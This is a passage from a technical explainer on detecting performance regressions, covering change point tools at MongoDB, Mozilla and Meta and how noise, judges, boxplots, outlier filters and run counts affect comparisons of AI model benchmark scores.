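Hunter's lead is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the measurements were one second apart within a single benchmark, whereas CI normally produces one result per build. PELT looks for the set of change points that best fits the data, with a penalty for each one, so its results depend heavily on the size of the penalty. When Costa and colleagues tested 12 methods on real results from Oracle's GraalVM, PELT did nearly as well as the best one.

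Their study also covered MongoDB and the SAP HANA database, and performance experts marked the changes by eye. A simple method called binary segmentation did best with default settings, reaching 94% precision and 83% recall. MongoDB's method was close behind, with an F1 of 0.86. Five experts reviewed each series, and they often disagreed. Of the 5,815 change points that at least one expert marked, all five agreed on only 618.

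Mozilla's system for Firefox is much stricter. Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla*, report that the system compares 12 to 24 results before a code change with 12 after it. It sends an alert only if t is above 7 and the change exceeds 2%. With 12 results on each side, a t of 7 means that the averages are about 2.9 standard deviations apart. On series that Mozilla's engineers had annotated, precision was 99% but recall was only 58%. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the scoring automatically credits every method with one correct detection per series. Over a year in production, engineers rejected 12.5% of the 3,912 alert groups as false and had not yet reached a decision on another 31%.

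DataStax donated Hunter to the Apache Software Foundation in 2024, and it is now called Apache Otava. Most of the later work went into speed. When a new result arrives, Otava recalculates only the last window or two, which helps make it at least 18,000 times faster than the first implementation. A developer can now change the threshold and see the new change points almost immediately.

None of these tools makes up for poor data. DataStax began with 14 daily results per test, found this far too few, and switched to about 30. One of its teams had about three false change points a month from unstable machines in a private data center, and none after it moved the tests to the cloud. *Continuous Performance Engineering HowTo* (Ingo, 2026) shows a benchmark whose results ranged from 88 to 154 nanoseconds on GitHub's standard test machines, but only from 73 to 75 on machines tuned for repeatability.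 Ingo's company sells access to the tuned machines, so the example may be a favorable one.

### Detecting changes of a hundredth of a percent

At Meta, a regression far too small for these tools to detect can still be expensive. FrontFaaS, the platform that runs Meta's PHP code, uses more than half a million servers, so a 0.01% increase in processor use takes up the capacity of more than 50 servers. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes two systems: ServiceLab tests code before release, and FBDetect monitors the live services for regressions that testing missed.

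ServiceLab (Chow, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the old and new versions directly instead of looking for change points. It replays recorded user requests to both versions and repeats the comparison, by default 25 times for FrontFaaS. It selects machines with the same type, processor architecture, operating system kernel and data center region. Even with 25 repetitions, a difference of 0.01% reaches two standard errors only if single comparisons have a standard deviation of no more than about 0.025%.

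ServiceLab also compares identical code with itself every two hours to measure its false alarm rate. Over two months, the rate was 0.6% for the median metric but at least 40% for the worst tenth of metrics. ServiceLab can use such results to choose a statistical test for each service and metric.

False alarms made up 21% of the FrontFaaS alerts that developers classified. Chow and colleagues estimate that ServiceLab missed about 32% of regressions, judging by those that later appeared in production. The median confirmed regression was 0.14%, which is 14 times the alert threshold of 0.01%.

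*FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) can't repeat a test under controlled conditions, so it relies on the volume of data. The smallest difference it can detect is proportional to √(σ²/n), where σ² is the variance of a measurement and n is the number of measurements. It reduces the variance by measuring each function in the code separately. Suppose a function uses 0.1% of a service's processor time, and a code change makes it use another 0.005%. Noise hides the increase in the service's total, but the function's own use has risen by 5%.

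To measure each function's share of CPU time, the servers regularly record which functions are running. A function that appears in 8 of 100 samples has a share of 8%. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.105% with 80% power takes over 6 million samples before the change and as many after it. At one sample per server per minute, FrontFaaS would have enough in about 13 minutes if sampling were the only source of noise. In practice, FBDetect analyzes four hours of data to find regressions this small and another six hours to see whether they persist.

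Most apparent changes do not persist. In one month, FBDetect's search for sudden shifts found 3.96 million change points in FrontFaaS. Only one in 365 were left after FBDetect discarded those that soon went away. Other filters removed regular daily patterns, duplicates, and apparent increases caused by moving code from one function to another. About 210 change points remained. In a one-month evaluation, FBDetect reported 217 regressions. Developers gave a clear verdict on 70 of them, and 21 of those 70 were false alarms.

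AI benchmarks have far less data than this. Detecting a drop of 0.01 points from 80% would take about 250 million questions for each model version, by the same calculation that gave about 6,500 for a 2-point drop.

### Series of model scores

Costa and colleagues excluded series with fewer than 50 results and note that change point methods do poorly with fewer than 30. A company that releases six model versions a year would need five years to collect 30 scores. MongoDB treats each result as a constant level of performance plus noise, with the level shifting only occasionally. But each new model is supposed to perform differently from the last, so a series of releases may have no stable stretches, however long it is.

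Training can provide a longer series, because developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as it learns. They could run a benchmark on each checkpoint and search the scores for sudden drops. However, scores normally rise during training, and E-divisive would split a steady rise into steps. The method is better suited to abilities that should stay constant, such as arithmetic in a model being trained to write more politely. For a rising score, a team could fit a smooth curve and search the deviations from it. Neighboring checkpoints also share most of their training, so their scores may be off in the same direction. This kind of persistent noise caused false change points at MongoDB.

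Daily tests of a model hosted by a provider are a better fit, because the score should stay flat unless the provider changes something. Suppose a customer asks the same 500 questions every day and the model gets 80% right. Random variation in its answers gives each daily score a standard deviation of at most 1.8 points. If the true score falls to 78%, one day's result is weak evidence of the drop. But if the customer compares the average score since the drop with the average for the 30 days before it, the difference is about 1.8 standard errors after three days, 2.7 after a week and 3.5 after two weeks. Such a shift would show that the service had changed, though not necessarily the model itself.

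Two weeks is too long for a developer who has to decide today whether to release a candidate. Daly and colleagues recommend using change points to find the latest stable stretch of results and checking whether the new result is an outlier relative to it. This catches large regressions immediately and leaves smaller ones for later. An AI developer can also run both versions repeatedly before the release to collect more data, as ServiceLab does, then use change point detection to monitor the released model.

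## Where does the randomness in a model's score come from?

Performance engineers look for noise mainly in the machine that runs the program. An AI model's score can also vary because of randomness in how it generates answers, other requests on its server, the judge that grades its answers, and the particular questions the benchmark includes. An evaluator can safely suppress some of this variation, but suppressing the rest would change what the benchmark measures.

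### The random choice of words

When a model draws a token at random, it uses a pseudo-random number generator, which turns a starting number, called the seed, into a sequence of random-looking numbers. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that the same seed reproduces the same answer if the model, prompt, sampling settings and numerical environment also stay the same. Customers of a hosted model rarely control all of these.

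A fixed seed makes a score repeatable but no more accurate. Suppose a model would average 80% over many runs, but one seed produces 78%. Every rerun with that seed gives 78%, so the result looks stable but is 2 points too low. Fixing the seed also does little to help compare versions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the method brittle because it works only on the exact same model. A candidate version with slightly different probabilities will eventually draw a different token from the same random number, and the rest of its answer can then differ.

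### Rounding

At temperature zero the model draws nothing at random, but its answers can still vary because of rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 and adds each 0.4 separately, it gets 100.4 each time and rounds it to 100, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

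Language models commonly run in a 16-bit format called BF16. Just above 1, the numbers this format can represent are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first makes 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 gives 1.0078. Each small number alone is less than half the gap and is rounded away when added to 1, so adding them to 1 one at a time gives exactly 1. In the more precise 32-bit format, FP32, both orders give the same result.

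To generate a single token, a model computes a huge number of sums, many with thousands of terms. The graphics processor (GPU) splits this work into parts, and the fastest way to split it depends on how many requests it is processing at once. Servers group requests from different customers into batches, which are larger when the server is busy. Other customers' requests can therefore change the order of the additions, which can change the last digits of the token probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies this as the main reason that hosted models vary at temperature zero.

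Yuan and colleagues, like many others, instead attribute the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab tested that explanation by multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and the results were identical to the last bit. But when the lab multiplied one row of a matrix alone, the result differed from multiplying the same row in a large batch.

These tiny differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different hardware setup, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. At temperature 1, this change would make the model choose "know" only about 3 percentage points less often, but at temperature 0 the model would switch from always choosing "know" to always choosing "have".

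Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark scores by running several models at temperature zero on 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation of the score across the 12 setups, in percentage points, for two models on two mathematics benchmarks.

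| Model | Benchmark | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 0.83 | 0 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so 9.15 points is a little under three questions. A model with a 50% chance of getting each question right would vary about as much. The DeepSeek model is a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before it answers, so it has many more chances to reach a near-tie between its top two tokens. Yuan and colleagues found that it often had such near-ties.

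Thinking Machines Lab wrote GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 Feynman answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. It only works within one type of GPU, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes. Yuan and colleagues instead store the model in 16 bits and do all the calculations in 32. Customers who use a model through a provider's API can't install either fix.

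### Agents that take different paths

An agent is a model that works in steps, for example by searching files, editing code and running tests. A program called a scaffold runs the model's commands and adds the results to the next prompt. One different word in the model's output can therefore change the command, its result and the steps that follow.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much this affects scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to check an agent's solutions to 500 real software problems. They tested three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2), each with two scaffolds (nano-agent and R2E-Gym) and at two temperatures (zero and the model's recommended setting). They ran each of these 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

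Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The table shows the average score, with the standard deviation between runs in parentheses.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
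| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

For the remaining pair, Qwen3-32B with nano-agent, the standard deviation was 0.7 points at the recommended temperature and 1.2 at zero. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the noise for any of the six pairs, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points for at least three of them. Ten runs are too few to show that the noise increased. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent differ by at least 3 points about 16% of the time, so a 3-point drop between single runs of two versions is weak evidence of a regression.

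The attempts diverged early. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position of the first different token was 5 at the recommended temperature and 56 at zero. In one case at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django, a framework for building websites. Two attempts were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in one file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

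The outcome of many tasks varies from run to run. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run. Given five attempts at each task, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time.

An agent's surroundings can also change between runs. A web page may have new content, a database may be slow, or a timeout may force the agent to retry. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed has no effect on any of this.

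### The judge

Automated tests can grade code, but a benchmark of essays or conversations often needs a judge, a model that grades another model's answers. The judge may grade the same answer differently each time.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three models each judge the same material three times with the same settings. On MT-Bench, the judge decides which of two chatbots did better in a conversation or declares a tie. The most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

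Haldar and Hockenmaier also compared the judge's verdicts with human ones on SummaC, a benchmark where the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source. Qwen 3's accuracy, averaged over consistent and inconsistent summaries, was 79.4% for a single run and 80.6% for the majority verdict of three runs. Turning off sampling made the judge more consistent from run to run but no more accurate, at 79.2%.

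Averaging over many answers makes the judge's noise much smaller. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini graded the same 200 answers per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average grades were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. These intervals were narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

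Suppose a judge repeatedly grades the same 500 answers, 80% of which are right, and gives the wrong verdict on a random 5% each time. The score will have a standard deviation of about 1 point between gradings. It will also average 77% instead of 80%, because right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one, so the judge's errors lower the score more often than they raise it. Averaging several gradings reduces the random variation but doesn't correct the 3-point error. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore measures a judge's consistency separately from its agreement with people.

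### The choice of questions

Wang distinguishes two kinds of noise. Prediction noise is the variation in score that comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. An inconsistent judge also adds to the variation on each question. Data noise is the uncertainty that comes from the benchmark containing only a sample of the possible questions. Rerunning the benchmark can't reveal data noise, because the questions stay the same.

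Let p be the probability that a model gets a particular question right, and s its average over all questions of this kind. The law of total variance splits the variance of a single graded answer into two parts:

total variance = variance of p across questions + average of p(1 − p)

The first part is the data variance, which is the variance of p and is large when the model finds some questions much harder than others. The second part is the prediction variance, which is the average of p(1 − p) and is large when the model often gets a question right on one run and wrong on the next. The data variance equals the average of p² minus s², and the prediction variance equals s minus the average of p², so their sum is s − s², or s(1 − s). Miller's formula for the standard error uses this sum, so it already covers both kinds of noise for a single run.

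Models can get the same average score in different ways. Suppose three models each average 50% on a benchmark of 100 questions. Model A always gets the same 50 questions right and the other 50 wrong. Model B has an even chance of getting each question right. Model C, based on an example from Miller, lies in between. Its chance p of answering correctly varies by question, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1.

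| Model | Data variance | Prediction variance | Standard deviation, same questions | Standard deviation, new questions each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 points | 5 points |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 5 points | 5 points |
| C | 0.083 | 0.167 | 4.1 points | 5 points |

Model A could easily score 45% or 55% on another 100 questions of the same kind, but a team that reran the same benchmark ten times would get 50% every time and might conclude that the score was exact. Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 agent tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on prediction noise alone. Averaging repeated runs would remove the noise in model B's score, but only more questions would reduce the noise in model A's.

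Real benchmarks show a milder version of this contrast. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which a group of models averaged about 83%. In one, the models answer questions about small tables of data, and in the other, they judge whether an argument is logically valid. The models were more consistent from run to run on each table question than on each logic question, but their success varied more across the table questions.

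The agent experiment allows a rough estimate of how much of the total variance is prediction variance. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym scored 34.4% on 500 tasks, so its score would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points between runs if all the variance were prediction variance. The observed standard deviation was 1.5 points. Since (1.5/2.1)² is about 0.5, prediction variance makes up about half of the total. With only ten runs, though, the true share could be as low as a quarter or close to 100%.

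Wang shows that evaluators can estimate prediction noise much more precisely from results on individual questions than from total scores. In a simulation with 100 questions answered five times each, the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions. Using question-level results for many pairs of models, Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than the data noise that remained after comparing the two models question by question.

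Data noise doesn't always matter. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions like them. If a company has collected the 50 tasks its customers rely on, it may care only whether the new version still does them. Model A's score would then be exact, and a drop from 50 to 48 would be a real regression. But most benchmarks are meant to measure an ability, and for that purpose the drop would be well within the noise.

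### Which noise to suppress

CI engineers suppress machine noise because it comes from outside the program. For example, EnergyTrackr fixes the processor's clock frequency so that a change in frequency isn't mistaken for a change in the code. But an evaluation should reflect the variation in a model's answers, because users will encounter it too. Each time someone asks model B a question, there is a 50% chance that the answer will be wrong.

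Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose the questions in the example are true-or-false and the model answers each with a single token. At temperature zero, it always gives its more likely answer, so every p above 0.5 becomes 1 and every p below 0.5 becomes 0, which turns model C into model A. Reruns now agree, but the data variance has tripled and the total variance is unchanged. Wang saw a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of code understanding. Most of the noise was data noise at temperature 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

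Setting the temperature to zero can also change the score. If the values of p were spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the model would score 67% at its normal temperature and 75% at zero. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other at temperature zero, while Devstral-2 hardly changed. A test at temperature zero can also hide a regression. If a candidate's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly falls from 95% to 55%, it will still get the question right every time at temperature zero, but users at temperature 1 will get a wrong answer 45% of the time.

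Users never deal with the judge, however, and a page may fail to load during a test for reasons unrelated to the model. Evaluators can treat these sources of randomness more like machine noise. They can grade each answer several times, and they can give the agent saved copies of web pages and databases or replay recorded tool outputs, as Hydari and Iqbal suggest. But an agent that takes a new path may issue a command that has no recorded output.

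## Do boxplots and outlier filters work on model scores?

Performance engineers usually plot their readings before they calculate a p-value, and many also remove stray values first. Their standard plot for both tasks is the boxplot, which shows the median, the quartiles and any points far outside the quartiles. *40 years of boxplots* (Wickham and Stryjewski, 2012) traces it to a "schematic plot" that the statistician John Tukey introduced in 1970.

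The box runs from the lower quartile, Q1, to the upper quartile, Q3, so it covers the middle half of the values. A line across it marks the median. The length of the box, Q3 − Q1, is the interquartile range (IQR). Tukey's rule sets a limit, called a fence, on either side:

lower fence = Q1 − 1.5 × IQR

upper fence = Q3 + 1.5 × IQR

Lines called whiskers extend from the box to the most extreme values inside the fences, and any value beyond the fences appears as a separate point. NIST's *What are outliers in the data?* gives an example with 90 values from 30 to 1,441. Q1 is 429.75 and Q3 is 742.25, so the IQR is 312.5 and the fences are at −39 and 1,211. Only 1,441 lies outside them. NIST calls it a mild outlier because it is less than three IQRs above the box, and calls values farther out extreme.

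Gang, Lin and Tong (2025) point out in *Unifying Boxplots* that Tukey called values beyond the fences "outside" or "far out" and did not label either kind as outliers. About 0.7% of values from a normal distribution fall beyond the fences, so 5,000 clean readings will produce about 35 such points. The rate is higher in small samples, because their quartiles are unreliable. With 5 to 20 clean readings, between 14% and 33% of samples contain at least one point beyond the fences. If the values have a long tail, as latencies do, the rule mostly flags slow responses. For an exponential distribution, it would flag the slowest 4.8%.

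### How energy tests use it

EnergyTrackr draws boxplots of repeated runs so that a developer can compare two commits. It also offers violin plots, which show the shape of the distribution. If half the runs use about 80 joules and the other half about 100, something probably changed between runs. A violin plot shows the two groups as separate bulges, while a boxplot shows one ordinary box from about 80 to 100.

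The tool applies Tukey's rule to whole commits, not to single runs. Within a moving window of the project's history, it removes commits whose energy use differs briefly from that of their neighbors. *Systematic Detection of Energy Regression and Corresponding Code Patterns in Java Projects* reports that this removed 42 of 1,944 commits in Jsoup, 25 of 788 in univocity-parsers and 38 of 500 in fastexcel. The fastexcel share, 7.6%, is about ten times what the rule would flag in a large, normally distributed sample. Some of these commits may have been measured badly. But a commit that wasted energy until the next one reverted it would look the same, and the filter would remove a real regression.

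Another common filter in energy testing removes readings more than three standard deviations from the mean. It can't work on small samples, because an extreme reading also inflates the standard deviation. No reading in a sample of n can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. For ten readings the limit is 2.85, so the filter would keep a reading a thousand times larger than the other nine.

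The choice of filter can also change the result. Gang and colleagues apply four rules to the values 9, 16, 18, 20, 20, 22, 22, 24, 26, 36 and 50. Tukey's rule and a rule that allows an average of half a false flag per dataset both flag 9, 36 and 50. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, set to 1%, flags 36 and 50, and the stricter Holm procedure flags only 50. The average of all 11 values is 23.9, but after filtering it is 21.0, 19.7 or 21.3, depending on the rule. Someone who tries several filters before choosing one can change the average by more than many regressions would.

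### Comparing two boxes by eye

Suppose the baseline uses 100 joules on average and the candidate 101.4, with 30 runs and a standard deviation of 2 joules for each version. The difference is 0.7 standard deviations, and Welch's t-test gives a p-value of about 0.009. But if the readings are normally distributed, the baseline's box runs from about 98.7 to 101.3 joules and the candidate's from 100.1 to 102.7. The boxes overlap for almost half their length, and many people would conclude that nothing had changed.

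The box shows how much single runs vary, not how precisely the runs locate the median. With 1,000 runs per version, the two boxes would overlap just as much, although the p-value would be far below one in a billion. The boxes in this example would separate completely only if the versions differed by about 1.35 standard deviations. With 30 runs per version, a difference that large gives a p-value of about 0.000003, so waiting for the boxes to separate sets a much stricter threshold than anyone would choose for this comparison.

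Krzywinski and Altman (2014), in *Visualizing samples with box plots*, describe a partial remedy, a notch in the box that marks an approximate 95% confidence interval for the median:

median ± 1.58 × IQR / √n

Here the notches extend about 0.8 joules on either side of the median, so the baseline notch spans 99.2 to 100.8 joules and the candidate notch spans 100.6 to 102.2, a slight overlap. Krzywinski and Altman warn that overlapping notches do not rule out a significant difference, though notches that don't overlap are good evidence of one. They also note that boxplots of 5 to 10 values from the same population can look very different, and they recommend plotting the individual values when there are fewer than five.

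Newburger and Elmqvist (2022), in *Comparing Overlapping Data Distributions Using Visualization*, tested how well people can judge by eye whether two samples come from the same population. They showed 212 members of the public pairs of samples with 36, 144 or 1,000 values each, and used a t-test at the 5% level to determine the correct answer. Participants regularly overestimated how far apart the samples had to be to count as different, and when the difference was small they did little better than guessing. Boxplots and idealized bell curves led to more accurate answers than more detailed plots, particularly for large samples. The participants had no statistical training and usually took less than ten seconds, so an engineer might do better. But anyone who overestimates how far apart two model versions' scores must be will tend to overlook real regressions.

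### The rule of non-overlapping ranges

The protocol of Danglot and colleagues uses a definite rule rather than an overall impression. A difference counts as a likely effect of the code change only if the two versions' ranges of readings do not overlap. On boxplots whose whiskers extend to the minimum and maximum, the ranges overlap if the two plots share any part of the scale.

How often the rule gives a false alarm depends on the number of runs. With n runs of each version and no real change, every way of dividing the 2n readings between the versions is equally likely. There are C(2n, n) ways, where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. In only two of them are all the readings of one version below all those of the other. So the probability that the ranges separate by chance is

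2 / C(2n, n)

For two runs each, this is 2/6, or one in three. The table compares it with the chance of detecting a real increase of 2 standard deviations, assuming normally distributed readings. The last column shows how often a t-test at the 5% threshold would detect the same increase.

| Runs per version | Ranges separate, no change | Ranges separate, real increase | t-test detects the increase |
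|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 77% | 22% |
| 3 | 10% | 62% | 46% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 38% | 79% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 9% | 99% |
| 30 | almost 0 | below 0.1% | almost 100% |

With two or three runs, the rule detects most large regressions, but only because it raises so many alarms. If a commit affects 40 tests and a developer runs each test three times per version, about four tests will have ranges that don't overlap even if nothing changed.

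The rule becomes nearly useless with many runs, because an additional run can widen a range but never narrow it. The highest of 5 normally distributed readings is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 30 is 2.0 above it. With 100 runs, the most the finished study used, two ranges would typically separate only if the versions differed by about 5 standard deviations. The protocol also includes confidence intervals, which are the better basis for a decision because they get narrower as the number of runs grows.

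The formula assumes continuous measurements and noise that varies freely from run to run. A model's score may violate both assumptions. Suppose that on every run the baseline answers the same 400 of 500 questions correctly and the candidate answers the same 399. Each range is then a single point, 80.0% for the baseline and 79.8% for the candidate, and the two never overlap, no matter how many runs the evaluator adds. The candidate does answer one question fewer on this benchmark, but that is almost no evidence about which version would do better on another 500 questions.

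### Boxplots of right and wrong answers

An energy reading can take any value, but most benchmarks record only whether an answer was right or wrong. Suppose a developer sends 400 harmful requests to each version of a model and records 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it complies. The baseline complies with 8 requests (2%) and the candidate with 20 (5%). The developer would want to know about this increase, which has a p-value between 0.02 and 0.04, depending on the test.

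The boxplots don't show the difference between the two versions. At least 95% of each version's values are zero, so Q1, the median, Q3 and both fences are all zero. Each box is flattened to a line at zero, and every harmful answer is plotted as an outlier at 1. The baseline's 8 outliers fall exactly on top of each other, and so do the candidate's 20, so the two plots look identical.

An automatic filter would do more damage. It would remove all 28 harmful answers, because they are outliers by Tukey's rule, and the software would then report that both versions refused every request.

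This also happens when failures are more common. On a benchmark where a model answers 80% of questions correctly, both quartiles are 1, so Tukey's rule would remove every wrong answer and raise the score to 100%. If the score is between 25% and 75%, the box stretches from 0 to 1 and the rule can't flag anything. Scores of 52% and 74% would then produce the same plot, since the median is 1 in both cases, but a drop from 51% to 49% would move the median from 1 to 0.

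Switching to another filter does not solve the problem. Gang and colleagues recommend using the median absolute deviation (MAD) when the IQR is zero, to keep a measure of spread. But an IQR of zero means that more than half the values are identical, so the MAD is zero too. The filter based on three standard deviations removes every failure if fewer than 10% of the answers are failures, and none if more are. It would change a model's rate of complying with harmful requests from 9% to zero, but leave a rate of 11% unchanged.

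Krzywinski and Altman discourage bar charts for most samples but consider them suitable for counts and proportions. A benchmark score is a proportion, so two bars at 2% and 5%, with confidence intervals, would show the regression that the boxplots don't show.

### Plotting the score of each run

Boxplots are more useful when each value is the score of a whole run. If the developer sends the 400 harmful requests ten times to each version, each version will have ten compliance rates, averaging 2% for the baseline and 5% for the candidate. Random variation in the answers gives these rates a standard deviation of at most 0.7 percentage points for the baseline and 1.1 for the candidate. The boxes would therefore normally be well apart, making the increase easy to see.

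Such a plot shows only prediction noise. If a model answers each question the same way every time, as model A did in the earlier example, its box collapses to a line, even though the data noise is no smaller.

A boxplot can mislead even when the box doesn't collapse, as in the SWE-bench Verified experiment described earlier. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, and averaging ten runs reduces this to about 0.5. But if prediction noise is about half of the total variance, as estimated earlier, the choice of tasks contributes another 1.5 points, which more runs won't reduce. A plot of the ten scores would make the average look about three times as precise as it is for coding tasks in general.

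Evaluators can rarely do 30 runs, and with only three or four there is no reason to draw a box. Plotting a dot for each run shows everything the box would, and also shows how few runs there were. The caption should give the number of runs and questions, and say that the spread does not include the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

### Plots that show more

Plotting how often each version succeeds on each question over repeated runs helps show what changed. In the example, the compliance rate could rise by 3 points because 12 requests that the baseline always refused now always get a harmful answer, or because 120 such requests now get one a tenth of the time. The average would be the same in both cases, but a developer would look for different causes. A histogram of each version's rates would show the difference, and so would a scatter plot of the candidate's rates against the baseline's.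 Rates based on ten runs are still noisy. A question with a true rate of 50% will show 20% or less, or 80% or more, about 11% of the time.

The most direct plot for deciding whether the candidate is worse shows the average paired difference with its confidence interval. For each request, the developer subtracts the baseline's result from the candidate's, which gives −1, 0 or 1. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of requests.

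Suppose that, in a single run of 400 requests, both versions comply with the same 4, only the baseline complies with another 4, and only the candidate complies with another 16. The average difference is (16 − 4)/400, or 3 percentage points. The standard deviation of the differences is 0.22, so the standard error is 1.1 points and the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 5.2 points. A plot shows this as one dot and one bar to the right of zero, so readers don't have to judge whether two boxes overlap. The interval accounts for both prediction noise and data noise.

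### When to drop an outlier

NIST advises finding out why an outlier appeared, and whether similar values are likely to keep appearing, before you consider removing it. For an AI evaluation, checking whether similar values are likely to recur means asking whether users could encounter the same failure.

Suppose nine runs of a 500-question benchmark score between 78% and 81%, and a tenth scores 61%. Random variation in the answers gives each score a standard deviation of at most about 1.8 points, so it can't explain a drop this large. Tukey's rule would correctly flag the run. The evaluator should then read the logs. If they show that the provider's server returned errors for a quarter of the questions and the software graded the missing answers as wrong, it makes sense to discard the run and repeat it. If the logs show nothing unusual, the run should stay in the results until somebody can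 explain it.

Agents often work inside a container, an isolated environment that holds the files and programs for a task, and containers sometimes crash. A reasonable rule would be to discard and repeat any attempt whose container stopped before the agent issued its first command. The team should set this rule before seeing any scores, apply it to both versions regardless of whether an attempt would have counted as a success or a failure, and report how many attempts it discarded from each version.

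The timing of a crash matters because the agent can cause it, for example by filling the memory. Suppose the baseline crashes its container on 10 of 500 tasks and the candidate on 30, and each solves 80% of its remaining tasks. If the evaluator drops all the crashes, both versions score 80%. If crashes count as failures, the baseline scores 78.4% and the candidate 75.2%. The lower scores are more accurate because a user whose task ended in a crash would count it as a failure.

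In a safety test, the rare values are usually what the evaluator is looking for, such as the 20 harmful answers in the example or the one task in 1,000 in which an agent deletes a customer's files. A filter should not remove these results for being far from the other values, because that distance does not suggest a measurement error. A grader may have misread some of the answers, but the evaluator can only find out by reading them.

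Tukey's rule can help a developer choose which answers to read. In the paired comparison, 380 of the 400 differences are zero, so the rule flags exactly the 20 requests on which the versions disagreed. They could read all 20 pairs of answers in an afternoon, starting with the 16 requests that only the candidate complied with.

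## How many repeated runs and how many questions are enough?

EnergyTrackr runs a commit's test suite 30 times by default, and each extra run makes the average more precise. Running an AI benchmark 30 times is less worthwhile, because extra runs reduce prediction noise but not data noise, so after a while only more questions help.

Suppose the baseline and the candidate both answer the same N questions, K times each. The standard error of the difference between their average scores is

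SE = √( (D + P/K) / N )

D is the data variance of the difference, which is large when the candidate is better on some questions and worse on others. P is the prediction variance of the difference, which is the sum of the two versions' prediction variances. The formula follows from the law of total variance.

The table uses 500 questions, D = 0.05 and P = 0.20. The last column gives the true drop that a test at the 5% threshold would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors.

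| Runs per version | Answers per version | Standard error | Drop detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2.2 points | 6.3 points |
| 3 | 1,500 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 15,000 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.0 | 2.8 |

Ten runs nearly halve the standard error. The next 20 runs lower it by only 0.1 points and require 10,000 more answers from each version. Collecting those answers on new questions instead would lower it much more, to 0.7 points with 1,500 questions and ten runs each.

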